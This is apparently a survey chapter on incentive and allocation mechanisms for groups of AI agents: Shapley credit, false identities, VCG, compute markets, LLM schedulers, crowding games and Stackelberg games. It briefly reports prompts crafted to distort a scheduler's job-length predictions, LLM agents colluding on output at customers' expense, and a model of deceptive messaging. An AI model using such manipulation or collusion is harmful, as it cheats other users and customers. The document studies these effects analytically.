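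Fair division doesn't make agents report their costs truthfully. Suppose the agent at the lever claims that pulling it costs 5 instead of 1. The apparent gain from cooperation falls from 9 to 5, so a Shapley split assigns each agent 2.5, and the agent that leaves pays the liar 7.5. The liar's real gain rises from 4.5 to 6.5, and its partner's falls to 2.5. With two agents, the liar gains half of whatever amount it adds to its cost, as long as cooperation still looks worthwhile. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the agents worked from a shared record of actions and rewards, so the results provide little evidence about agents with private costs.

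Another problem is that the payment comes after the reward. In the Escape Room, the agent that leaves receives its 10 before it owes anyone 5.5, and a purely self-interested agent would keep all 10 unless a contract or the prospect of future work made it pay. In the market designed by Gemp and colleagues, by contrast, a buyer pays for an unfinished task before working on it. A platform could avoid the problem by holding the reward until the agents agree, but then each agent could threaten to delay the settlement.

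### When one agent enters as two

An owner can also gain by presenting its agent as two agents, without lying about its costs or skills. Suppose two agents need each other to earn 12 dollars, so each gets 6. One owner then divides its agent's work between two identities, perhaps a researcher and an editor, and the job can't succeed without both. The team appears to have three equally necessary members, who get 4 dollars each. The owner collects 8 dollars for the same work, and the other agent gets 4.

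Yokoo and colleagues use this example to prove that no rule can simultaneously distribute the whole reward, pay interchangeable agents equally, and make false identities unprofitable. The first two requirements force the 6–6 split before the owner divides its agent and the 4–4–4 split afterwards.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, derive how the gain grows. If a job needs all $n$ agents and one enters under $k$ names, its Shapley pay is multiplied by

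$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

In the 12-dollar example, the owner earns 9 dollars with three names, 10 with five and almost 11 with ten. Each extra name adds less than the one before, so even a small fee per extra name limits how many are worth using. At 50 cents for each extra name, the owner does best with four, which bring in 9.60 dollars before fees. The fee would have to be at least 2 dollars to deter the owner from splitting at all.

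Splitting lowers an owner's payoff when the pieces can replace each other. If A needs only one of an owner's two identities, the owner gets 4 dollars for the pair instead of 6 for a single agent. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a case where a player that splits into five such pieces loses two-thirds of its payoff. But an owner that knows how the parts of a job fit together can split only when doing so pays more.

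A designer can remove the gain from splitting by giving up one of the other requirements. The Banzhaf value averages an agent's contribution over all groups of the others, counting each group equally. Under it, each of the two agents in the example gets 6 dollars. After one agent splits into two identities, each of the three identities gets 3 dollars, so the owner of the two still gets 6. But the payments now total 9 dollars, and the remaining 3 go to nobody.

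Another approach is to divide the reward among skills and pay each agent for the skills it declares. The names agents use then make no difference, but agents may hide skills. If A's skill works with either of two skills that belong to one owner, the owner gets 4 dollars for declaring both (2 for each) and 6 for declaring one. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, remove this incentive by fixing the proportions between skills in advance, using the Shapley values when every possible skill is present. Here those values are 8 for A's skill and 2 for each of the owner's. If the owner hides one skill, A and the owner divide the 12 dollars in the ratio 8 to 2, so the owner gets 2.40 instead of 4. This can be unfair, because A would also get four times as much as a partner that had only one skill, although neither can earn anything without the other. The designer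 must also know what every combination of skills is worth, and false claims of skill must be easy to detect.

False identities are easy to create in open agent markets. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. It cites a study by Xiong and colleagues that flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on three blockchains as possible participants in coordinated campaigns.

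Deposits, computing puzzles or identity checks would make identities harder to create, but *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that buyers and sellers would have to agree on them beforehand. It instead rates a provider by tracing payments outward from providers that the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker the equivalent of 20% of the targeted buyers' total spending, about 23 times as much as under a standard recommendation method. This makes fake customers expensive, but it wouldn't stop an owner from splitting one agent's job between two identities, since both do real work and can earn good ratings honestly.

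Burnat and Davidson study markets for training data. They group similar contributions and pay each group as one participant. When a seller submitted copies or near-copies under several names, this cut its pay from 1.74 times its honest share to 0.96 times. The method can't link dissimilar work from the same owner, such as a researcher's and an editor's. For that, a platform would need evidence of the ownership itself, such as a shared payment account.

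### Estimating credit before the work

Shapley-Coop settles most of the credit after the task. Eslami's August 2026 paper proposes estimating each agent's credit earlier and using the estimate to decide which agents to contact. A predictor estimates an agent's Shapley value, minus the cost of running the agent, from the task, the agent's past results and the team so far. The system is more likely to contact an agent with a higher estimate, and an estimate of zero gives a 50% chance. After the task, the predictor trains on the agents' calculated Shapley values.

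Eslami also assigns a penalty to each channel between two agents, which covers the tokens they exchange, the delay, and the risk that one agent's mistake misleads the other. The system should open a channel only if the value it adds exceeds this penalty. Five agents need ten channels if they all talk to one another, but only four if all messages pass through one agent acting as coordinator. The system uses these penalties in its planning, not in paying the agents, so they don't by themselves give an agent a reason to send fewer messages.

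Eslami simulated a simpler rule, which keeps adding the agent with the largest immediate contribution until that contribution no longer covers its cost. The simulation used eight artificial agents with random skills and 500 tasks. It did not test the predictor or the channel prices, and it ran no language models.

| Team | Average size | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 8.00 | 38.8% |
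| Random group | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| One agent at a time | 1.96 | 99.5% |
| Best possible | 1.97 | 100% |

The simulated agents were specialists whose skills overlapped little, which Eslami says favors this rule. When Eslami added bonuses for particular pairs of agents, the rule's result fell as low as 66%, because the rule can miss agents that need each other. In the example of two agents that earn 12 dollars only together, neither adds anything alone, so the rule hires nobody. Their Shapley values are 6 each, so a good estimate of those values would bring in both. But hiring by Shapley value can also bring in too many agents. In the example with A, B and C, B and C would both look worth hiring at a cost of 1 each, although A needs only one of them. The estimate for each therefore has to change once the other has joined.

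The rule also performed worse as Eslami increased the noise in the estimates. Its share of the best possible value fell from 99.5% to 79.2%, and the share of tasks on which it found the best team fell from 87.5% to 3.5%.

### Why VCG needs exact contributions

Agents that know how a system estimates their value may try to influence the estimate. Eslami expects them to avoid difficult tasks, exaggerate their confidence or send needless messages to look useful. Under ideal conditions, VCG payments would remove the incentive to misreport, but Eslami considers it an open question whether payments based on noisy Shapley estimates could do the same.

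Even exact Shapley payments lack this property. In the Escape Room, VCG would pay the agent at the lever 10, the reward it makes possible for the other agent. This payment stays the same whatever cost the agent reports, as long as cooperation still appears worthwhile, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. The agent that leaves would pay only the lever's cost of 1, so the platform would have to supply the other 9. The Shapley split needs no subsidy, but it rewards exaggeration because the lever agent's pay rises with the cost it reports.

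The VCG guarantee depends on the agent's gain exactly matching total welfare, apart from an amount the agent can't influence. If a lie leads to a team worth 9 instead of one worth 10, the liar loses exactly 1. But if the platform estimates contributions and overpays the agent by 2 when it chooses the worse team, the agent gains 1 by lying. A small lie usually reduces welfare only slightly, so even a small payment error can make it profitable.

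Random errors unrelated to an agent's report matter less, because they average out for an agent that cares only about expected profit. But when a predictor is trained on the agent's own record, the agent can change what the predictor learns.

Repetition can reduce the problem, but a team that forms for a single job doesn't have many rounds to learn from. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) describes a mechanism that learns agents' values from noisy results and approaches truthfulness and individual rationality only as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The paper also proves that, even with honest agents, no such mechanism can in general keep its total shortfall from exact VCG below the order of $T^{2/3}$. The average shortfall per round can shrink no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

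## Dividing scarce compute and capacity: bids, schedules and crowding

Agents that share a machine have to divide its capacity as well as the money they earn with it. Under VCG, each agent must report what every possible share of the machine is worth to it. In 1997, Frank Kelly proposed a simpler rule for network traffic. Each agent bids a single sum of money, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) reports that this rule can lose up to a quarter of the best possible welfare when bidders act strategically.

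### One bid for one share

Suppose agent $i$ bids $x_i$, all the bids add up to $X$, and the whole capacity is worth $V$ to the agent. If half the capacity is worth half as much, the agent's payoff is

$$u_i = V\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i .$$

Take four agents that each value the whole capacity at 16 dollars. A slightly higher bid raises an agent's share at the rate $(X-x_i)/X^2$, so the agent keeps raising its bid until

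$$16\,\frac{X-x_i}{X^2} = 1 .$$

If all four bid the same amount $x$, then $X = 4x$ and the left side is $3/x$. Each agent therefore bids 3 dollars, receives a quarter of the capacity, worth 4 dollars, and nets 1 dollar. If each bid 1 cent, the shares would be the same and each agent would net 3.99 dollars. But if one agent then raised its bid to 66 cents, it would take 96% of the capacity and net about 14.6 dollars, so bids of 1 cent are not an equilibrium.

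With identical agents, the bids only move money to the seller, and the capacity produces 16 dollars of value either way. Welfare falls when the agents differ. If one agent values the whole capacity at 16 dollars and another at 8, they bid 3.56 and 1.78 in equilibrium. The first gets only two-thirds of the capacity, so the total value is 13.3 dollars instead of 16. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the equilibrium achieves at least three-quarters of the best possible welfare (a price of anarchy of at most 4/3), as long as each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to an agent than the one before. No welfare is lost if every agent ignores its own effect on the price, as a very small bidder might.

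### How Gemini played

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this mechanism in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, with agents running on Gemini Pro. Each agent had its own session and couldn't see the others' reasoning. In the main example, two agents each valued the whole capacity at 2, so in equilibrium each would bid 0.5 and net 0.5.

How the agents bid depended largely on their instructions. Agents told to maximize profit in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium, while those told to maximize total profit over several rounds changed their bids only slowly. When the prompt didn't specify a time horizon, play swung between these two patterns.

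A fourth prompt, for a ten-round game, produced cooperation. In it, Yao and colleagues explained that if all bidders cut their bids by the same factor, their shares stay the same and their costs fall. They advised the agent to signal with a low bid, match low bids from others, and punish anyone who exploited it. Over three successive runs, the agents' payoffs approached the highest total they could reach together. Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate, but the agents were following a strategy given in the prompt. The experiment shows that Gemini can follow such a plan without talking to its partner, but not that it would have come up with the plan itself.

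One agent's reasoning shows how the advice worked. After it cut its bid to 0.1 and its partner cut to 0.2, the agent noticed that its profit had risen from 0.50 to 0.57, even though it now received only a third of the capacity. It decided to stay at 0.1, expecting the partner to match it so that both would earn 0.90. But by the payoff formula, the partner was already earning 1.13 and would have earned less by matching.

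Simpler learning programs can behave differently. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) cites a proof that bids in the repeated Kelly game converge to a Nash equilibrium if all agents use one particular bidding rule.

### The same agents as producers

In the second game, a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. With two firms and a price of 15 minus total output, each firm produces 5 in equilibrium and earns 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. In the published run, both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75, and the other had followed it to 3.75 by the fifth. Yao and colleagues don't say whether these agents received advice similar to that given in the Kelly game.

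The agent's cooperation depended on its partner's output and on how many rounds remained. When the researchers raised the partner's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, the agent raised its own back to 5. The agent returned to 3.75 after the partner cut its output to 2.5. Near the end of the game, the agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and to 5.25, its best reply, in the last.

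Yao and colleagues explain this by supposing that each agent maximizes

$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j\neq i}\hat\pi_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}(x_i-x_j)^2 ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is its own profit and $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ is its guess at agent $j$'s profit. The weight $\theta_i$ measures concern for the others' profits, and $\gamma_i$ measures dislike of unequal actions. In the Cournot run, $\theta_i$ rose from 0 to 1 as the agents came to trust each other and fell again towards the end. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned fairness, which fits this account. But each move supplies one equation for two unknown weights, so the researchers had to set one of them to zero to calculate the other. They interpret the return to 5 as punishment for inequality, for example, although 5 is also simply the equilibrium output.

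With more than two agents, cooperation appeared only when the agents could see what each other agent had done. When they saw only the total, they played erratically. Yao and colleagues consider this irrational because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its profit. But an agent needs more than the total to match or punish a particular rival, so the agents may have had a good reason to behave differently when they saw only the total.

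Yao and colleagues call the cooperative outcome the social optimum, but they add up only the agents' payoffs. In the example with four bidders, the seller collects 12 dollars in equilibrium and almost nothing when the bids are tiny, so the bidders gain exactly what the seller loses. Matching low bids can also waste capacity. If the agents that value it at 16 and 8 dollars bid the same amount, they split it equally and produce only 12 dollars of value, less than the 13.3 in equilibrium. In the Cournot game, collusion clearly harms customers, who get 7.5 units instead of 10 and pay 7.50 for each instead of 5.

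### Google's market for training chips

A company that divides its computers among its own teams doesn't need to earn anything from their bids. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses credits to divide several hundred thousand chips for training AI models. Business units pay for their purchasing power in real dollars, and each unit's administrators give its teams an income in credits. An automatic bidder spends each team's credits according to its priorities, and the market sets new prices about once a minute.

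If a team bids $b_i$ credits for a type of chip, can use $d_i$ chips, and faces a price of $p$, it receives

$$\min\left(d_i,\ \frac{b_i}{p}\right).$$

The system sets $p$ so that the teams' allocations add up to the supply. When every team could use more chips than it can afford, $p$ equals the total bids divided by the supply, and the formula becomes Kelly's rule.

Credits let teams show how urgent their work is. Suppose two teams share two chips for two days. Team A's work is urgent on the first day and almost worthless on the second, and team B's is the reverse. If the company only asks how many chips each team wants, each asks for two every day and gets one. With credits, A spends its credits on the first day and B on the second, so each gets both chips on its urgent day and does almost twice as much valuable work.

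Ignoring urgency also gives teams a reason to misreport. Some schemes give priority to teams that have used less so far. A team with minor work today may then request nothing to protect its priority for tomorrow, even though a chip it could have used sits idle.

In a pool run by the market, an average of 93% of the chips of one popular type were in use, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. The pools handled different work, which may explain part of the gap. Prices also changed what teams did. When Google introduced a new type of chip, it was very cheap at first because little software ran on it. Teams adapted their software without being told to, and the price rose almost to that of the older chip.

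Sivan and colleagues prove that the market is efficient in the sense that no other allocation could help one team without hurting another. The proof assumes that no team is large enough to affect prices and that teams can predict their needs and future prices. The real system also relies on company policy to prevent sabotage. Teams pay only for jobs that run, so a team could raise prices for everyone else at no cost to itself by requesting every chip of one type in one location for a job that will probably never start. VCG payments could discourage this, but Sivan and colleagues worry that paying different prices for the same chips would confuse users.

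### A schedule with debts in place of money

A university department can't easily charge its research groups for computer time, and if it asked them to rate their jobs from 1 to 10, they would learn to answer 10. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this situation, called SPEC. In each of $T$ periods, each of $n$ agents receives a new job, but the server can run only one job. A waiting job expires with a fixed probability in each period. Only the agent knows what its jobs are worth and how many are waiting.

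The benchmark is an agent's ideal utility, which is what it would get if the server ran the most valuable $1/n$ of its jobs without delay, where $n$ is the number of agents. Even a planner who knew everything couldn't always achieve this for every agent. Suppose jobs expire immediately and each of four agents independently has a valuable job in a quarter of the periods and worthless ones otherwise. Nobody has a valuable job in 32% of the periods ($0.75^4$), so the agents can get at most 68% of their ideal utility on average. With many agents, this limit falls to 63%. If jobs can wait for a long time, it approaches 100%.

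In each period, every agent reports how many high-valued jobs it has, meaning jobs in the top $1/n$ of its own range. SPEC picks at random among the agents that report at least one. An agent could try to win more often by always claiming to have such jobs, so SPEC estimates the harm that each report does to the others:

1. It draws a second report at random from those that an honest agent might have sent at that point.
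2. It simulates the future twice, once with the actual report and once with the random one, using the same chance events in both simulations.
3. It stops when the two simulations reach the same state, or at a time limit, and counts how many high-valued jobs each of the other agents lost or gained because of the actual report.
4. It adds the result to an account for each pair of agents.

An honest agent's reports are sometimes higher than the random ones and sometimes lower, so its effects on the others average out to about zero. An agent that keeps exaggerating builds up a debt. If it owes too much to any other agent, SPEC treats its reports as zero until the debt falls below the limit. The method adapts the compensation payments in Csóka's three-agent decision, using debts instead of money.

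If $v_i^*$ is agent $i$'s ideal utility per period and $\lambda$ is the best fraction of it that a fully informed planner could guarantee, an honest agent's expected total is at least

$$\lambda\, v_i^*\, T - \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{nT}\right),$$

even if all the others conspire against it. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Without them, suppose ten agents share the server for 10,000 periods and one agent's high-valued jobs are all worth 1. Its ideal total is 1,000 and the error term is 316, or 32%. Over a million periods, the error falls to about 3%. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for a cluster that runs for years than for a short project. Giving the server to a random agent each period would be simpler, but could do very badly. With 200 agents and a 10% chance of expiry per period, some agents would get no more than 5% of their ideal utility.

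The theorem guarantees honest agents a minimum, but honesty may not be an equilibrium. For example, an agent might have valuable jobs only half as often as the definition of "high-valued" assumes, so an honest report would include some worthless jobs. By leaving them out, the agent speeds up the queue and gets more of its valuable jobs done. In this case the deviation also helps the other agents.

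### Prices that react too quickly

Many schedulers use a shadow price to stay within a long-term limit, such as an energy budget. This is an internal number that rises when the scheduler uses the budget too quickly and falls when it uses the budget too slowly. The scheduler takes the value each agent reports, subtracts the shadow price of what the agent's job would consume, and gives the machine to the agent with the highest result.

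In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) show that agents can game a shadow price that changes after every round. For example, an agent might hold back a minor job today to lower tomorrow's price, when it has an important job to run. In a simulation of repeated 1,000-round games, agents learned to misreport through trial and error, and welfare fell.

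The remedy has three parts. The scheduler keeps its prices fixed for a stretch of rounds, so a false report doesn't immediately affect future prices. VCG-style payments remove the gain from lying in the current round. The scheduler also makes some decisions at random, so that even a small lie lowers an agent's expected payoff. But changing prices more slowly makes the scheduler less efficient. With a standard learning method, the total welfare lost over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$. Dai and colleagues reduce this to about $\sqrt{T}$ by having the scheduler predict how much the agents will consume at each possible price. Over a million rounds, this reduces the loss from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can reduce the growth below $\sqrt{T}$ here, even with honest agents.

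Unlike SPEC, this mechanism requires real payments, and it guarantees that nearly honest reporting is an equilibrium but not that an honest agent is safe from a conspiracy. The result is also relevant to Google's market, where prices change every minute. That market's efficiency proof avoids the problem only by assuming that no team can affect a price.

### Fair schedulers for shared processors

Engineers who build schedulers for language models usually aim instead to stop one user's work from holding up everyone else's. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for agents that each send many requests at once. It works out the order in which the agents would finish if they shared the processor equally, then serves them one after another in that order. If two agents each need the full processor for 10 minutes, equal sharing finishes both after 20 minutes. Serving them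 in turn finishes one after 10 minutes and the other still after 20.

In a test with 300 agents, Justitia cut average completion time by 57.5% compared with a scheduler that shares the processor equally at every moment. It delayed only 8% of the agents, by 26% at most.

Justitia has to predict how much memory an agent will use and for how long. A small neural network for each type of agent makes this prediction from the text of the request, with an average error of 53%. When Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the true figures by random factors of up to three, average completion time rose by only 9.5%. But they don't consider users who deliberately make a large job look small, which would produce errors that consistently favor those users. This is a realistic concern, since *Jumping the Line* (2026) shows that specially written prompts can distort another scheduler's length predictions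 and get faster service. An owner might also gain by splitting a job between two agents, because Justitia considers each agent's work separately and puts smaller jobs first.

*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Duru, a scheduler that needs no forecast of an agent's remaining work. Duru compares the work an agent has done with what an equal share would have allowed. Suppose four jobs share one processor for an hour. Each is entitled to 15 minutes' worth of work, so a job that has completed only 10 minutes' worth has a score of 1.5 (15 divided by 10), and Duru moves it up the queue. Duru reduced the score of the worst-off 1% of agents by 44.4% on average, while total output stayed between 92% and 127% of the comparison systems' output.

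Users who don't have to submit a forecast have less to falsify. A job also can't increase its share by creating helper agents, because the helpers divide the job's existing share. But an owner that submits the work as two jobs is entitled to two shares. False names exploit the same weakness under the Shapley value.

### Seven small models and a limited resource

Some agents share a resource without prices, accounts or a scheduler. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Agents that used it scored a point if there was enough room and lost one if there wasn't. The scoring was reversed for agents that held back.

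The agents ran on small older models with 124 to 410 million parameters. A model received the number of agents that had tried in each recent round and predicted how many would try next. Software turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent had a disposition between 0 and 1, which determined how far it followed the prediction or did the opposite. In some versions, agents adjusted their dispositions after seeing their scores.

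Model diversity and learning together increased overload when there was room for fewer than half of the agents, and reduced it almost to zero when there was plenty of room. Johnson attributes the difference to the size of the groups that formed. When agents could also sense one another and join those with similar dispositions, they usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three acting together causes an overload if there is room for only one or two agents, but fits if there is room for four. In a larger test with 15 agents, group formation reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them, and increased it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

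Johnson recommends cheap, identical agents when resources are scarce. But the population that did best under scarcity used no language-model predictions. Each agent decided at random whether to try, with a probability equal to the share of agents that would fit, such as two in seven when there were two places for seven agents. Agents must know the capacity to follow this rule, and those in the other populations didn't know it. The population that did worst under scarcity consisted of identical models that learned, so diversity is harmful only in comparison with the random rule.

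With room for only one agent, the group-forming population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, while the weighted coin would have done so about 26% of the time. Johnson also reports that some agents won 84.2% of the time in these conditions, mostly by staying away from a resource that others were overloading. This counted as a win in the game but would not get an agent's work done.

### A warning that filled one road

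Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied crowding with newer models. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of agents on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in three of the four versions of the experiment, a daily message.

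| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads every day and ended up together on the other one. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the same road day after day. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any agent on it could have cut the trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. The split was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it lasted all 100 days of an extended test. Most of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding the road.

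Every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this. Similar advice made older models bid worse in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced the average trip under the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when given only the tip.

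People didn't have this problem. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which kept the roads balanced. Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same roads in groups of 20 and gave every traveler the warning.

| Agents in the group | People in the group | Average trip, agents | Average trip, people | Average trip, everyone |
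|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 10 | 67 | 57 | 62 |
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 44 | 71 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents on one road and 5 people on the other, the agents' trips would take 80 minutes and the people's 40, so the people were close to the best result they could get. They did this without knowing how many of the others were agents, and when asked, they guessed about two-thirds whatever the true number. The average for the whole group doesn't show whose trips the crowding lengthened. If these had been real trips, the people who had let an agent choose for them would have lost the time.

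Warning only some of the agents worked better than treating them all alike. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip was 71 minutes when all of them received yesterday's times, 65 when 5 received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. The average would have been lower still, about 61 minutes, if each of the 50 agents in the main test had chosen its route by flipping a fair coin. A road operator could therefore send each agent its own randomly chosen route, and no agent would have a reason to ignore the advice if it expected the others to follow theirs.

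## Leaders and followers: language models in Stackelberg games

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment before choosing its own action. For example, a road operator is the leader when it fixes its routing advice before drivers set out, and the drivers are followers who respond to that advice.

Suppose a retailer can audit a tester's work or not, and the tester can work carefully or skimp. Careful work is worth 2 dollars more to the retailer than skimped work, and an audit costs the retailer 1 dollar. The tester does better by skimping if the retailer doesn't audit and by working carefully if it does. Each cell gives the retailer's payoff in dollars, then the tester's.

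| | Tester skimps | Tester is careful |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Audit | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the retailer saves 1 dollar by not auditing, whatever the tester does. The tester can work this out, so it skimps and the retailer gets 2. If the retailer first commits to auditing every job, the tester is careful and the retailer gets 3.

The retailer does even better by committing to audit a random half of all jobs. The tester then expects $0.50 whether or not it is careful. If it chooses to be careful, the retailer averages $3.50. Raising the audit rate to 51% makes careful work pay the tester more than careless work, and the retailer still averages $3.49.

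In general, if $r(x)$ is the follower's best response to the leader's strategy $x$, the leader solves

$$\max_x \; u_L\big(x, r(x)\big).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player takes the other's strategy as given. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyzes the same game with the leader's payoffs lowered by 1 and explains how to find the best commitment. For each possible follower response, the leader finds the most profitable mix of actions that makes this response optimal for the follower, and then picks the most profitable of these mixes. Skimping is optimal for the tester if the audit rate is at most one-half, and the retailer's best rate in that range is zero, which earns it 2. Being careful is optimal if the rate is at least one-half, and the retailer's best rate is then exactly one-half, which earns it 3.50. A computer can find the best commitment quickly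 even for large games, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

### What a commitment requires

The leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, and the follower must see that commitment before acting. Conitzer points out that an announcement alone is not enough. A retailer that only promised to audit would still save a dollar by not auditing, so the tester would expect no audit and skimp.

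The tester also has to know the audit rate but not which jobs the retailer will audit. If the tester knew before starting a job whether it would be audited, it would be careful only on the audited half. The retailer would then average 2.50, less than if it audited every job.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches terms in game theory with terms in machine learning. It lists frozen weights as a counterpart of credible commitment, since a model can't change its strategy through further training if its weights are fixed. But the other side would also need to know what the model will do and verify that the operator won't replace the model or its prompt.

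Commitment does not help in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The best mixed strategy to commit to in such a game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

### The rule-maker as leader

A mechanism designer is a leader because it publishes and commits to the rules before the agents choose their reports. A second-price auction depends on this commitment. If the winner bids $10 and the runner-up bids $7, the auctioneer would earn $3 more by charging the winner its own bid. Bidders who expected this would bid less than the item is worth to them, as they do in a first-price auction.

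A designer can also lead by changing incentives during the work. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), the leader sets a quality target and a cost subsidy for each turn, and the follower then decides how many resources to use. The leader doesn't control that decision directly, so it has to choose a target and subsidy that make the right amount of resource use worthwhile for the follower.

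A strategy-proof rule makes the followers' responses easier to predict. Under other rules, the designer has to forecast how the followers will respond, which is difficult when their behavior depends on prompts the designer can't see.

### Prompts as strategies

Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, builds this uncertainty into a model of a sender that leads and a receiver that follows. Each uses a language model that it can steer only by choosing a prompt. The game has four steps:

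1. The sender chooses a prompt $x$, based on its private information.
2. The sender's model produces a message $m$ with a probability that depends on $x$.
3. The receiver sees the message and chooses its own prompt $y$, based on the message and its private information.
4. The receiver's model produces an action $d$ with a probability that depends on $m$ and $y$.

The payoffs depend on the message and the action. The players choose prompts, but each prompt leads only to a probability distribution over outputs.

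The first solution concept assumes that the sender knows how the receiver's model works and what the receiver knows. In a reasoning equilibrium, the receiver's prompt is best for the receiver given the message, and the sender's prompt is best for the sender given how the receiver will respond. The message and action probabilities that these prompts produce form the corresponding behavioral equilibrium.

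The second concept, a conjectural reasoning equilibrium, drops the assumption that the sender knows the receiver so well. The sender instead has a family of guesses, each of which assigns probabilities $\tilde\mu^\xi(d \mid m)$ to the receiver's actions. The sender's prompt must be the best one if its chosen guess $\xi^*$ is right. The guess must also fit the receiver's actual behavior $\sigma_D$ at least as well as any other guess in the family:

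$$\xi^* \in \arg\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\mu^{\xi}(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\sigma_D(\cdot \mid m)\big)\Big].$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The average covers only the messages that the sender's chosen prompt produces, so a guess can fit those messages perfectly and still lead the sender to a worse choice. Suppose a seller can ask 8 or 5 dollars for a service that costs it nothing to provide. It believes that buyers accept 8 half the time and 5 in 60% of cases, so it asks 8, expecting to earn 4 dollars per buyer rather than 3. If buyers do accept 8 half the time but would always accept 5, the guess fits everything the seller observes, yet the seller earns a dollar less per buyer than it could. It never finds out because it never asks 5.

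There may also be no equilibrium of this kind. Suppose the seller has only these two guesses:

| | Buyers accept 8 | Buyers accept 5 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1 | 50% | 60% | 8 |
| Guess 2 | 20% | 90% | 5 |
| Actual behavior | 25% | 65% | 5 |

When the seller asks 8, the responses fit guess 2 better, so it lowers its price to 5. The responses then fit guess 1 better, so it raises the price back to 8. Zhu proposes that senders revise their guesses from experience, but doesn't prove that this process converges.

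The receiver sees only the message, not the probabilities behind it, so a sender in this model can't gain by committing to a random mix. In the audit game, a leader whose follower can't see the probabilities could earn 3 but not 3.50.

Zhu's example is a contest between a sender of deceptive messages and a defender. The sender earns 1 if the defender acts on the message and 0 if the defender ignores it. The defender weighs the risk of trusting a false message against the harm of ignoring a genuine one. Zhu supposes that the sender's model produces one particular message 94% of the time and that a cautious defender acts on it 27% of the time. Zhu then gives the sender's expected payoff as 0.94 × 0.27, or about 0.254, which leaves out whatever the sender earns from other messages.

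Zhu assumed these probabilities and ran no language model to obtain them. The example shows how to describe such a contest in the theory's terms, but it doesn't test whether either side's prompt is the best available, whether the sender's guess fits the defender, or whether real models would reach the supposed equilibrium.

### A leader that chooses the training questions

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training several language models together. The leader is a bandit algorithm, a program that learns by trial and error which options bring the highest rewards. The followers are the language models.

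The leader moves first by drawing an instruction from its current probability distribution. Two models compete by answering it, and the remaining models judge each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score gives more weight to judges with better reputations. The scores are then used to update the competitors' reputations, the leader's probabilities and the models themselves.

The leader earns a higher reward for instructions that are difficult but not hopeless, and for instructions that produce a useful gap between the two scores:

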